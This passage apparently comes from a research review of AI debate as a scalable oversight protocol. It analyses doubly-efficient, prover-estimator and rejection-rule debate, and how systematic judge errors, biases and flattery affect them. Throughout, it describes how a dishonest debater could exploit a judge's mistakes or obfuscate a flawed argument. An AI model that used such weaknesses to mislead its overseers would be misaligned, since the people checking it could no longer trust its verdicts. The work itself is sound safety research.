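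*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. M searches the literature, drops studies with a clear methodological flaw, keeps the randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and pools their results. H judges whether a given study has a clear flaw.

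In an online comment, Irving splits the safety of such a scheme into two questions:

1. Are all perturbed versions of the full computation safe?
2. Does training by debate produce one of those versions?

A perturbed version is, roughly, M with some of its answers changed. At best, training can be expected to produce something close to M(H), because debaters are imperfect and their predictions of human answers are slightly off. Irving notes that if people are systematically biased, the full computation may already be unsafe. For example, if reviewers nearly always miss a certain statistical flaw, M pools the flawed studies with the sound ones, and even a perfect debate reproduces that result.

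M could in principle work around a systematic error by asking different questions. Irving thinks this demands a lot of M, and the next section covers protocols that do part of it for M. The theorems below are mainly about whether debate reaches M(H), but the conditions they place on M are also relevant to whether M still works when the judge is wrong.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have had to search every possible solution to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater to slightly more work than running M once, but put no limit on the dishonest debater. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of M, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the verifier decides the debate by checking that step, which takes at most one question to a person however long the computation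 is.

Alice has to fill in the human answers by predicting them. In this theorem, Alice is honest if she reports what H would answer, even when H is wrong. Suppose reviewers overlook the flaw in one caffeine study. If Alice writes that the study is flawed, Bob points to that step, the reviewer disagrees with her, and she loses. To win, she has to write that the study is sound and use that answer in the rest of her argument. Her final answer is still correct if that study makes no difference to the pooled result, and otherwise it is wrong.

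The main theorem lets human answers vary. H now picks a rater at random and returns that rater's answer. At each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then fixes the answer for that step, and both debaters supply a random number for the draw so that neither can rig it. Bob can stop at any step to object to Alice's probability, and the verifier then polls raters on that one question. For example, if Alice said that three quarters of raters would call a study flawed, she wins if the poll comes out close to three quarters, and Bob wins otherwise.

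Small errors in the stated probabilities could add up over a long computation, so the theorem needs M to be fairly insensitive to them. M is K-Lipschitz at H if, for every other oracle H′ and whatever question M starts from,

|Pr(M(H) = yes) − Pr(M(H′) = yes)| ≤ K × max over q of |Pr(H(q) = yes) − Pr(H′(q) = yes)|.

Suppose a computation M uses human answers, and shifting the probability of each answer by at most one percentage point shifts the probability of M's output by at most K points. If M, run in full, gives the right answer with probability above 2/3, then the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent, an honest advantage of at least 0.2. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this probability further. The number of human answers needed grows as K² and does not depend on the length of the computation.

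The number of answers required can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, an objection from Bob requires about 20 million answers to the same question when K is 1, and about 2 billion when K is 10. Constants in proofs like this are usually much larger than needed in practice, and the computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. But the number grows with K², so only insensitive computations can be checked with relatively few answers.

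Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition with two statistics about a population. Take 100 people who each answer yes or no. If M returns the answer of one person picked at random, its chance of outputting yes is the mean, and K is 1. If M instead outputs whether the number of yes answers is odd, K is 100. If all the answers were certain and each now has a 1% chance of flipping, the mean moves by at most one percentage point, while the odd-or-even answer is wrong 43% of the time. Checking the odd-or-even computation would also take 10,000 times as many human answers as checking the mean.

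Under this condition, small errors reduce M's accuracy gradually. If M is right with probability above 2/3 and K is 5, every human answer could be off by three percentage points and M would still be right more often than not. But the condition measures error by the largest shift in any one answer, which is not the same as ε.

The difference matters as soon as a single answer is wholly wrong. Suppose H′ agrees with H on every question except one, where H always answers yes and H′ always answers no. The largest shift is now 1, so the output can change by at most K. If K is 1 or more, this bound is uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The mean of 100 answers has K = 1, and so does a computation that asks one fixed person and returns the reply, so the Lipschitz condition gives both the same bound. Yet one wholly wrong answer moves the mean by only one percentage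 point, while it can reverse the output of the other computation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explicitly leave open whether debate can verify computations when the oracle errs on a limited set of queries, whether arbitrary or random. Polling more raters doesn't solve the problem. If most raters share a mistake and Alice correctly predicts it, her answer will survive Bob's objection however large the poll.

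### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate has another cost, which is that Alice must write out the whole argument. For a large software change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. A debate that follows one branch at a time avoids the expense but runs into obfuscated arguments, where both sides know that a flaw exists and neither can find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still builds the argument. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to locate the flaw and only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

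1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice is more likely to collect a small starting reward the more probable Bob finds her answer.
2. Alice declares Bob's latest probability too high, too low or about right, and breaks the disputed claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false among the sub-claims.
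4. The protocol works out what Bob's new estimates imply for the claim above. If they conflict with his earlier probability in the direction that Alice named, she gains in proportion to the gap. If they conflict in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, ideally the one where Bob is furthest off, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. At the leaf, the human judge answers, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's last probability was from that answer.

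The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ each round. If Bob lies early, he must eventually contradict either himself or the judge, and by then the penalty is larger than what he gained by lying.

Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. His estimates correctly imply that the argument fails. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's error is only ten points. If she repeats the trick in the next round, his error will be about one point. She gains very little from an argument that would have beaten an opponent who had to name the flaw.

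A dishonest Bob could turn this move against a sound argument. Faced with a correct proof of 99 steps, he can insist that exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be it. His estimates are consistent with one another, and each is only about one point off, so an honest Alice has almost nothing to gain by challenging any of them. The theorem excludes such arguments with the following assumption:

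Let z be the correct answers to the sub-claims, and let z′ be any random set of answers in which each answer, taken by itself, is wrong with probability at most δ. The decomposition is ρ-stable at that step if, for every δ > 0 and every such z′, the conclusion drawn from z′ differs from the one drawn from z with probability at most ρδ.

Stability must hold at every step that Alice's argument might reach. It restricts only the separate probabilities, so errors on different sub-claims may be correlated in any way. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

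A majority vote among studies can easily satisfy the assumption. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works. Reversing the majority takes 17 wrong studies. If someone picks those 17 at random from the 66, each of the 66 has about a 26% chance of being wrong and the conclusion always flips, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study reverses the majority, and ρ is 50. For the proof of 99 necessary steps, ρ is 99. Since ρ never exceeds the number of sub-claims, every argument is stable to some degree, and the assumption helps only when ρ is much smaller than that number.

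Under the theorem, if Alice can answer all her sub-claims and her argument is ρ-stable, honest play earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average over a debate of d rounds, whatever Bob does. If she answers some share of questions wrongly, there is a Bob who can hold her average reward below that level by about the same share, using not too much more computation than she does. Training should therefore push Alice towards correct answers if it lets Bob adapt to each change in her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

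The assumptions have to hold on nearly every question, though. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, guaranteeing that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly requires that stability and her ability to answer the sub-claims each fail on at most one question in 25,600. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q) for q sub-claims per step, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so a direct vote among 99 studies is far from feasible. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

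Alice loses when the only argument she can find is unstable, even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, since a false answer with an unstable argument also loses. They suggest using a proof-checking program for delicate steps such as mathematical proofs and keeping debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

That safety covers only flaws the debaters can't find. If the judge's mistakes change M(H) from no to yes, Alice earns a reward for saying yes under both halves of the theorem.

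### How much judge error a stable argument can absorb

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor protocol that puts a lower bound on the chance of catching a lie. Alice again breaks a claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. If Bob shows that the decomposition is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using weights that he calculates from the structure of the argument. If Alice's conclusion is false, these weights give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a sub-claim that she answered falsely. For example, if Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her conclusion, Bob picks one of those 66 at random. If the majority is really the other way, at least 17 of those 66 answers are false, so his chance of picking one is at least 17/66, or about 26%. Over d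 rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d, so about ρ^d debates are enough to expect a catch.

Bob never has to know which sub-claim is false. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds on every question, whereas the prover-estimator theorem holds on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if the leaf questions are all different and the human can only be queried as a black box. Reliable checking then takes on the order of ρ^d human answers.

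Bob's weights can also measure how much judge error the full computation survives, although Li and colleagues do not use them this way. Suppose the judge's wrong answers at the leaves reverse the output of M. Then the sub-claims that come out wrong at the top step must carry at least 1/ρ of the weight there, the wrong ones beneath each of those must carry at least 1/ρ of its weight, and so on down. The wrong leaves together carry at least 1/ρ^d of the total. If the judge's error rate ε, measured on the questions that Bob's sampling would reach, is below 1/ρ^d, M(H) is therefore correct. This holds even if the errors are fixed and fall in the worst possible places. For three rounds of majority votes with the same margin each time, the numbers are:

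| Studies in favour, of 99 | Wrong studies needed to reverse one vote | ρ | Debates to expect to catch a lie | Judge error rate that M certainly survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 | below 1.7% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 162 | below 0.62% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 | below 0.13% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 | below 0.0008% |

These figures are pessimistic because they allow for errors in the worst places. In the tree model with two sound replies to each challenge, independent errors did no harm up to a rate of 38%. That tree has ρ = 2 per round, so after ten rounds the guaranteed level is only 0.1%, or 1,024 badly placed wrong answers among about a million leaves. We can't tell from the theorems how far real judges' errors are from the worst pattern.

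As in the caffeine example, a dishonest Bob can go straight to a leaf that the judge gets wrong instead of sampling at random, even when M(H) is correct. Alice then loses if she has told the truth about that leaf. She is safe if she predicts the judge's mistake, agrees with it, and relies on the rest of the argument to support the conclusion, which must still be stable with the mistake included. The theorem therefore protects the truth of the final answer but not of every statement in the debate, and it requires an honest debater who knows which mistakes the judge will make.

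Another theorem assumes that a small share of wrong answers is harmless. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops the second debater and has a single AI system prove its result to a verifier who spot-checks it. The main condition is that the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when any small share θ of the human answers changes. The verifier then needs roughly 1/θ human answers, multiplied by the number of layers if later questions depend on earlier answers. The robustness condition covers completely wrong answers, which the Lipschitz condition does not. The vote with 66 of 99 studies in favour gives the same result if any 16 answers are wrong, so its θ is about 16%.

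Chen and colleagues consider it natural to require robustness, since human judgment is already error-prone and an output that hinges on a few answers means little. They suggest creating it through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority. Against systematic errors, redundancy has the same weakness as similar replies in the tree model. The judge's errors also reduce the margin that the spot checks rely on. If the judge wrongly rejects 10 of the 66 supporting studies, a further six wrong answers are harmless but a seventh reverses the vote. The proof system must then be strict enough to catch a prover who lies about only seven studies.

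### Twenty queries and the weight of each

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the number of bits a verifier must inspect, across the question and the transcript, to decide correctly. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only as the logarithm of the input size, so an input of a million bits needs around 20 queries. When the answer depends on every bit of the input, no protocol can use fewer queries than the logarithm of the input size, and letting the verifier choose bits at random saves at most about three queries.

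The proof uses the same technique as the simplest doubly-efficient protocol. Alice writes out every elementary step of the verifier's own computation, and Bob gives the address of a step he says is wrong. The verifier reads the address, then checks whether Alice is right by reading the step's two inputs and her result, which are one bit each. If there are a million steps, the address takes 20 bits, so 20 of the 23 bits the verifier reads are used to locate the step.

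Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not discuss the effect of a misreading, but it can be worked out from their construction. If the judge misreads one bit of the address, the verifier goes to a different step, where a lying Alice's working is probably sound, and she wins. With an independent 1% chance of misreading each of 20 bits, the verifier goes to the wrong step in about 18% of debates. Random errors like these are easy to correct. Reading every bit three times and taking the majority cuts the figure to about 0.6%.

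A fixed misconception is harder to repair, because Bob can point to the one step that the judge gets wrong, as he did with 91 in the prime count. The full computation might combine a million answers in a way that one wrong answer wouldn't change. The debate's outcome depends on that one answer, unless Alice has foreseen the error and written the judge's answer into her working. Saving human time therefore shifts the burden from the judge to the honest debater, who must know in advance every mistake that the opponent could point to.

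The figure of 20 queries also comes from a model with no human oracle. Its verifier follows fixed rules without error, and its debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both human judgments about values and debaters with limited computing power as open problems.

### Which judge errors each result covers

| Result | Judge errors it covers | Judge errors it leaves out |
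|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed human answers | None, since the human answers define the right result | Every error that changes M(H) |
| Doubly-efficient debate, random human answers | Disagreement between raters, and small shifts on all questions at once | Even one answer that is wholly wrong |
| Prover-estimator debate | None directly; stability limits the effect of small errors in Bob's estimates | Fixed errors at the leaves that change M(H) |
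| Li and colleagues' protocol | Fixed errors on less than 1/ρ^d of the sampled questions, by the calculation above, if the honest debater can foresee them | Larger shares, and errors the honest debater fails to foresee |
| Single-prover proofs for robust computations | Any errors within the share θ, with spot checks strict enough for the remaining margin | Errors on more than that share |
| Debate query complexity | None | Random slips, unless the judge rereads, and any fixed misconception that the opponent can point to |

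A low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee that a judge falls within the limits in any of these results. The Lipschitz condition depends on the worst single answer, robustness depends on the answers that M uses, and the 1/ρ^d level applies to the questions that Bob's sampling reaches.

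## Can a protocol tolerate a bounded share of wrong judgments?

In the protocols described so far, either the full computation has to work around the judge's mistakes or the honest debater has to foresee them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes debate rules that partly compensate for these mistakes. He starts with a computation N that would be safe to act on if people made no mistakes, or only random ones, but isn't safe with real judges. Developers could use N to build a computation that is more robust to mistakes and hold an ordinary debate about it, or they could keep N and change the debate. Both approaches rely on his assumption that the human oracle H errs on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ, without our knowing which ones.

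### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Before they argue, Bob names a set of questions. Formally, he picks a classifier R that returns 1 for questions in the set and 0 for all others. Two rules then apply:

1. Rewrite: if the debate puts a question x to the judge and R(x) = 1, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
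2. Infrequent: the set may cover at most a share ε of the questions, so Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε for x drawn from μ.

Bob's power to falsify the judge's answers also lets him correct them. Suppose Alice's statement is false and the judge's mistakes would let her win. Those mistakes cover at most a share ε of μ, so Bob could name exactly those questions and give the right answer to each. The debate would then run as if the judge made no mistakes, and Alice would lose. Bob therefore has at least one set of changes that wins whenever the statement is false. He can use any winning set, so he doesn't need to know the right answers. To find one, he needs to know which answers the outcome depends on, and Irving at first makes this possible by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.

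The same reasoning shows exactly when Alice wins. If Bob changes a question's answer in the same way wherever it comes up, unlimited debaters always reach the output that N gives with his changes included. If changing the answers on some permitted set would turn that output from yes to no, Bob names that set and wins. If no such set exists, Alice has a winning line of argument whichever set he names. She therefore wins exactly when

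N(H′) = yes for every H′ that differs from H on at most a share ε of μ.

A judge who makes no mistakes is one such H′. If Alice wins, N would also output yes with that judge, so her statement is true. Irving summarizes this as requiring her argument to hold even when a share ε of the answers is wrong.

### One argument that survives and one that fails

Suppose μ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions, each about whether a particular study gives sound evidence that a drug works. If ε is 1%, Bob may name 10 of them. Alice claims that most of the 99 studies of one drug give sound evidence for it. She lists at least 50 that she counts in favour, Bob disputes one, and the judge answers the question about that study.

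| Studies that are sound | Studies the judge would approve | Left after Bob names 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 66 | 56 | Alice wins with a true statement |
| 55 | 55 | 45 | Alice loses with a true statement |
| 45 | 53 | 43 | Alice loses with a false statement |
| 66 | 56 | 46 | Alice loses with a true statement |
| 49 | 60 | 50 | Alice wins with a false statement |

If the judge would approve 66 studies, Alice lists 50 of the 56 that Bob didn't name, and the judge sides with her whichever one Bob disputes. If the judge would approve only 55, any list of 50 contains at least one study that Bob named. Bob disputes that study and changes the answer to no, so Alice loses even though the judge was right about all 99 studies.

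In the third case the judge wrongly approves eight flawed studies, which would be enough for a false majority in an ordinary debate, but Bob's allowance is large enough to reverse them. In the fourth case the judge wrongly rejects ten sound studies, and Bob then removes ten more. A true statement is therefore sure to win only if it can withstand errors on a share 2ε of the questions, with ε for the judge's mistakes and ε for Bob's changes. Here that requires at least 70 sound studies.

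In the last case, the judge makes 11 mistakes, one more than the assumption allows, and Alice wins with a false statement. But that statement is as close to being true as a false one can be. If only 45 studies were sound, Alice could win only if the judge wrongly approved at least 15 others. For votes like this one, protection weakens gradually once the judge's error rate passes ε. The judge could also make hundreds of mistakes about other drugs without affecting this debate, because Bob names his set after hearing the statement and can use his whole allowance on it.

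Because Bob names his set before Alice argues, she can choose an argument that the set does not defeat. Suppose either of two separate votes would establish that the drug works, each with 55 of 99 studies in favour and no study in common. Bob needs six names to overturn one vote and twelve to overturn both. If he has fewer than twelve, Alice can use a vote he left intact. If he could wait for her to commit to one vote, six names would be enough to defeat her.

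Alice cannot defend very precise statements under these rules. In the prime-counting game, let μ give equal weight to every number below 2²⁰. There are 82,025 primes in that range, but Alice can't defend this figure, because Bob can reverse the answer for a single number. With ε at 1%, he can reverse 10,485 answers, so the highest lower bound she can defend is 71,540 primes.

Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate, too, is useful only on stable questions. The rejection rule goes further by also letting Bob undo the judge's mistakes in Alice's favour at the leaves.

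### Which questions count towards ε?

Irving says his own protocol is misleading unless one specifies whether the distribution μ is natural or induced, because a judge who rarely errs on the natural distribution may often err on the induced one.

A short calculation bounds the damage. Let ν be the induced distribution, E the set of questions that the judge gets wrong, and C the largest value that the ratio ν(x)/μ(x) takes on any question. The judge's error rate on the induced distribution is then

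ν(E) = Σ ν(x) = Σ [ν(x)/μ(x)] · μ(x) ≤ C · Σ μ(x) = C · μ(E) ≤ Cε,

where each sum runs over the questions x in E. If ε is 1% and C is 50, the judge could be wrong on up to 50% of the questions that come up in debates, which for yes-or-no questions is no better than tossing a coin. The judge reaches this rate if debaters ask every misjudged question fifty times as often as people ordinarily do.

C depends only on the most over-represented question. If debaters raise even one question that never occurs naturally, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This could well happen. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI agents will make errors that don't resemble human ones and offer arguments that people can't evaluate. Records of how well people answer ordinary questions would contain few examples of either.

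In other cases the bound Cε is too pessimistic. Suppose some questions come up fifty times as often in debates as in the natural distribution, so that they make up 0.1% of the natural distribution but 5% of the questions asked in debates. All other questions keep roughly their natural frequency. If the judge's error rate on the natural distribution is 1%, the bound allows an error rate of 50% in debates, but the actual rate is at most about 5.9%, even if the judge gets every over-represented question wrong. Developers who know how much more often debaters ask each kind of question can therefore often guarantee an error rate lower than Cε.

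The choice of distribution affects the rejection rule in different ways:

- If both the error assumption and Bob's limit use the natural distribution, Bob can still name all the judge's mistakes, so false statements still lose. But with C at 50 he could name up to half of the questions that come up in debates, and few true statements would survive.
- If the error assumption uses the natural distribution and Bob's limit uses the induced one, the judge might be wrong on half of the questions in debates while Bob may name only 1% of them. False statements can then win.
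- If both use the induced distribution, the protocol protects against false statements and Bob's allowance stays small. The developer then has to assume that the judge rarely errs on questions that the debaters themselves chose.

Developers may not even know the natural distribution. They can observe the induced one, but they still have to assume that error on it is low, and training tends to raise that error. UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a related point in its alignment research agenda. Guarantees from learning theory usually cover a share 1 − ε of cases and treat the failures as randomly spread, but in the worst case for safety, a capable model controls where the failures occur.

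Developers would also often train with an AI model that imitates the human judge, so Buhl and colleagues ask for two bounds, one on the human's systematic error and one on how often the model's judgments differ from the human's. If people are wrong on 1% of questions and the model differs from them on 2%, the model may be wrong on up to 3%, and Bob's allowance would have to cover the full 3%.

### A frozen copy of Bob

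Bob can't write his set down, because even for questions only 100 bits long, a complete list would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries. But if he decided case by case whether a question belonged, he could claim that whatever question came up had been in his set all along. Irving's solution adapts cross-examination, a rule that Barnes and Christiano developed to handle ambiguity in their debates between people.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says three lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If her opponent disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each count is defensible on some reading of "between". Under cross-examination, the opponent may question a copy of her from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know which count he will dispute. If the copy says "between 5 and 10" leaves out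 5, the second count is wrong. If the copy says it includes 5, the two ranges overlap, and adding the counts includes 5 twice. If different copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

In the formal model, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are too long to write in any transcript. A debater can commit to such a solution without writing it out, because copies of the debater can answer questions about any part of it. Bob's set is also too long to write out, and Irving has him commit to it in the same way:

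1. The debate starts with a question x.
2. The developers take a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff. To find out whether a question y is in the set, they ask Cliff whether to reject it. They restore Cliff from the snapshot after each answer, so he remembers nothing.
3. They draw questions from μ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

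Since Cliff starts afresh each time, his answer can depend only on the starting question and the question in front of him. Alice and Bob both continue from the state the snapshot recorded, so both know what Cliff would reject. Alice needs to know this to avoid the set in her argument.

The check in step 3 is easy to run if developers can draw questions from μ, because only Cliff has to answer them. Suppose the limit ε is 1% and they draw 5,000 questions. A Cliff at the limit rejects about 50, and one at twice the limit rejects about 100. If the developers disqualify any Cliff that rejects more than 72, they misclassify either kind less than 1% of the time. The sample has to grow in proportion to 1/ε, so a limit of 0.01% would take about 500,000 questions. Cliff could save his rejections for questions that look as if they came from a debate, and the check wouldn't detect this. If μ is the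 natural distribution, he could then reject many questions in debates while rejecting few in the test.

Irving leaves a harder problem open. Cliff knows only the starting question, yet he must be able to judge any leaf question that might come up later. This is easy for the vote among 99 studies, since Cliff can choose ten of them in advance. In a deep argument, he would have to foresee much of the tree to recognise which leaves could decide the outcome.

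One could instead build Cliff step by step as the debate moves down the tree, but Irving doesn't know how, because different branches can ask the same questions. If Bob splits his 1% allowance equally between two branches in each of ten rounds, each final branch gets 1/1,024 of it. A question about one death register might carry 0.5% of μ and come up in every branch. His full 1% would let him name it once for the whole tree, but it exceeds the allowance of each final branch. If every branch gets the full 1%, Bob can name different questions in each, and together they may cover far more than 1% of μ.

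If the debaters have limited computing power, Bob can use only sets that have an efficient description, which raises a further doubt about the protocol. Some systematic errors have such a description, such as "questions about sentences with a qualifying phrase". A group of unrelated misconceptions may not, and Alice could exploit one of them without Cliff having a rule that identifies it. Irving's intuition is that "something meaningful can still be said" about limited debaters, but he is not confident.

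### How large should ε be?

Commenting on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without true answers to check against. Irving suggested comparing the judge with expert teams, but this also requires knowing μ, which he considers hard. He also suggested that developers could raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on a useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly.

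Irving says that this second option "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as the task allows, which may be too little for the judge's error rate. If research stalls once ε exceeds 3% and the judge is wrong on 5% of questions, the developers will settle just below 3%, and they will have no way to tell from this procedure that the allowance is too small.

Wei Dai also doubted that many questions have an argument robust to an ε-share of errors. In his example, he replaced the human with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice claims that a program T stops, and the share of errors is measured under μ, which gives equal weight to all programs up to some size. The oracle answers relevant to T concern a tiny fraction of these programs, so Bob can name every one of those answers as an error. Alice then loses unless she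 can prove her claim without the oracle.

Irving didn't answer the analogy, and the drug example shows how serious the problem is. If μ covers a million studies instead of 1,000, Bob is allowed to name 10,000 of them, far more than the 99 that Alice's vote depends on, so even a unanimous vote would lose. An allowance that seems small across all human knowledge can exceed the evidence on any single topic.

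Developers could narrow μ to the questions that one argument uses. Chen and colleagues count errors this way in their robustness condition, which concerns the share of answers that change within a single computation. With a 1% limit on 99 studies, Bob could not name even one. But it is then much harder to believe that the judge stays within the limit. A judge who misreads statements about death registers may be wrong on 1% of medical questions overall and on 30% of those in a debate about registers. The error assumption is more plausible for a broad μ, but Bob can then block nearly everything, so the protocol would be of little use.

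Wei Dai asked whether Bob picks the classifier after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff he does, since the snapshot comes after step 1. Suppose Bob instead had to name one set in advance for debates about 10,000 drugs, each with 66 of 99 studies in its favour. Reversing one vote takes 17 names, so his 10,000 names would reverse only about 6% of the votes. The guarantee would be weaker, though. Bob would choose the set that wins him the most debates overall, which might leave some of the judge's mistakes in place, so individual false statements could win. Cliff would also have to work out even more in advance.

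### Is one number enough to describe human error?

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, argued that the whole approach needs a much more complex theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and their accuracy also varies with their skill and the difficulty of the task. Some causes of error produce mostly random mistakes, while others, such as manipulation through flattery, can produce mistakes in a predictable direction. He suggested that AI systems could study human errors as part of learning what people value, if they are already close enough to aligned to want to do this well, and that debate might help check that they are.

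Some of this fits into Irving's assumption. If a judge is wrong on 1% of questions when rested and 5% when tired, and is tired a fifth of the time, ε is 1.8%. Developers could treat the judge's condition as part of the question and measure μ accordingly. Manipulation is harder to include. Irving's oracle takes a question and returns an answer, so its mistakes are the same whatever the debaters said beforehand. If earlier flattery can make the judge misread a leaf question he would otherwise get right, the debaters create mistakes during the debate. Cliff, frozen before the flattery, may not have rejected the question.

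The direction of the errors also matters. *Can we trust the judge?*, a later proposal for testing debate protocols, would model human judges using signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two cases apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. Suppose one judge wrongly rejects 20% of sound studies and wrongly approves 20% of flawed ones, while another wrongly rejects 2% and wrongly approves 38%. If half the studies are sound, both judges are wrong 20% of the time. In the drug debate, though, the second judge makes nearly twice as many mistakes that help Alice win with a false statement. Irving notes a similar bias in a later comment, that people tend to be hopeful about new safety schemes, and many organisations want AI systems to do safety research under this sort of oversight. *Can we trust the judge?* would also build known biases into the adversarial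 training of debaters, so that Bob learns to look for flaws a human judge would miss.

### Work since the proposal

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda for its Alignment Project, treats the central problem as open. It raises the question of whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit systematic human bias. The estimator, which no longer has to locate the flaw in an argument, would then have the power to reject questions.

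The agenda also describes a direct problem for Irving's rule, which is that most practical computations contain at least one unstable step. For example, Alice may have to work out what a vague question means before she presents any evidence, and a mistake there ruins everything after it. Under the rejection rule, Bob would name the question about that meaning and win, however much evidence she had. UK AISI expects accidental mistakes at such points to do less harm than strategic ones, and asks for a proof that avoiding only intentional mistakes requires less stability. It also asks for a natural-language counterpart to the theorems on computing with unreliable parts, which show how to turn unstable computations into stable ones.

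The protocol of Li and colleagues resembles the rejection rule in that Bob can win by showing that Alice's decomposition is too sensitive. He shows this from the structure of her argument and the answers she claims, so the protocol needs no outside distribution μ and avoids Wei Dai's problem of a set that is tiny overall but covers a whole topic. Li and colleagues also show that the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues is a special case of low sensitivity, in which every answer carries the same weight. But Bob cannot change the judge's answer in the protocol of Li and colleagues. If the judge wrongly approves enough flawed studies to create a comfortable false majority, both Bob's sensitivity objection and his spot checks fail.

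All these results concern debaters who already play well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study how debaters learn from a judge who is sometimes wrong. In each round the debaters receive a new question, propose an answer, argue about it and see the verdict, but never the true answer. They know a class of possible judges but not which one they face. A round counts as a mistake if they propose a wrong answer. Lechner and colleagues mostly consider debaters who cooperate to find the truth, which avoids the difficulties that competition can bring.

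If every verdict is correct, the best deterministic strategy makes at most d mistakes over any number of rounds, where d measures how hard the class of judges is to learn. If k verdicts are wrong, then for some classes every strategy makes on the order of k × d mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average, so no class is worse than this by more than a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly than k.

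If d is 20 and 1% of the verdicts in 10,000 rounds are wrong (k = 100), learning through debate could lead to 2,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. That is 20% of all rounds, whereas an ordinary learner's error rate approaches 1% over a long enough run. The effect can appear even in a simple class. In one example, the true answer is the same for every question, and cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average over any number of rounds if the verdicts are correct, but at least 1.5k if an average of k verdicts are wrong.

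Lechner and colleagues call learning through debate brittle for this reason. In the terms used here, the failure is gradual, since doubling the number of wrong verdicts about doubles the number of mistakes, but each wrong verdict can add many mistakes. The factor of d applies to the worst classes of judges, and nobody has measured d for human judges.

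## How far do known biases move human judges of debates?

Irving's rejection rule needs a bound on how often the judge errs, and nobody knows that figure for people. Psychologists have, however, documented many kinds of error. *Man and machine* (2026), a review comparing human and automated judgment in the courts, lists controlled experiments in which jurors or professional judges showed confirmation bias, hindsight bias and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure or claim they meet). These experiments show that a bias exists, but not how often it would change the verdict in a debate. A few recent studies come closer to measuring that, because their participants judged debates or checked an AI model's answers.

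### Biases that help any debater and biases that help the liar

A judge who is impressed by long speeches will favour whichever debater talks more. A bias is truth-neutral if it helps a debater equally whether they defend the true answer or a false one, and falsehood-favouring if it helps the liar more. The judge who skips qualifying phrases has a falsehood-favouring bias in the drug-trial debate, because only the liar gains from that mistake.

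The difference matters because an honest debater can exploit a truth-neutral bias as well as a dishonest one can. If the judge favours long speeches and both sides make them, neither gains an advantage, and the judge decides on the merits again. A falsehood-favouring bias leaves the honest debater at a disadvantage even when both sides are equally skilled. In practice the two kinds of bias are harder to separate, since an honest debater can speak at length but can't use a logical fallacy and still be arguing honestly.

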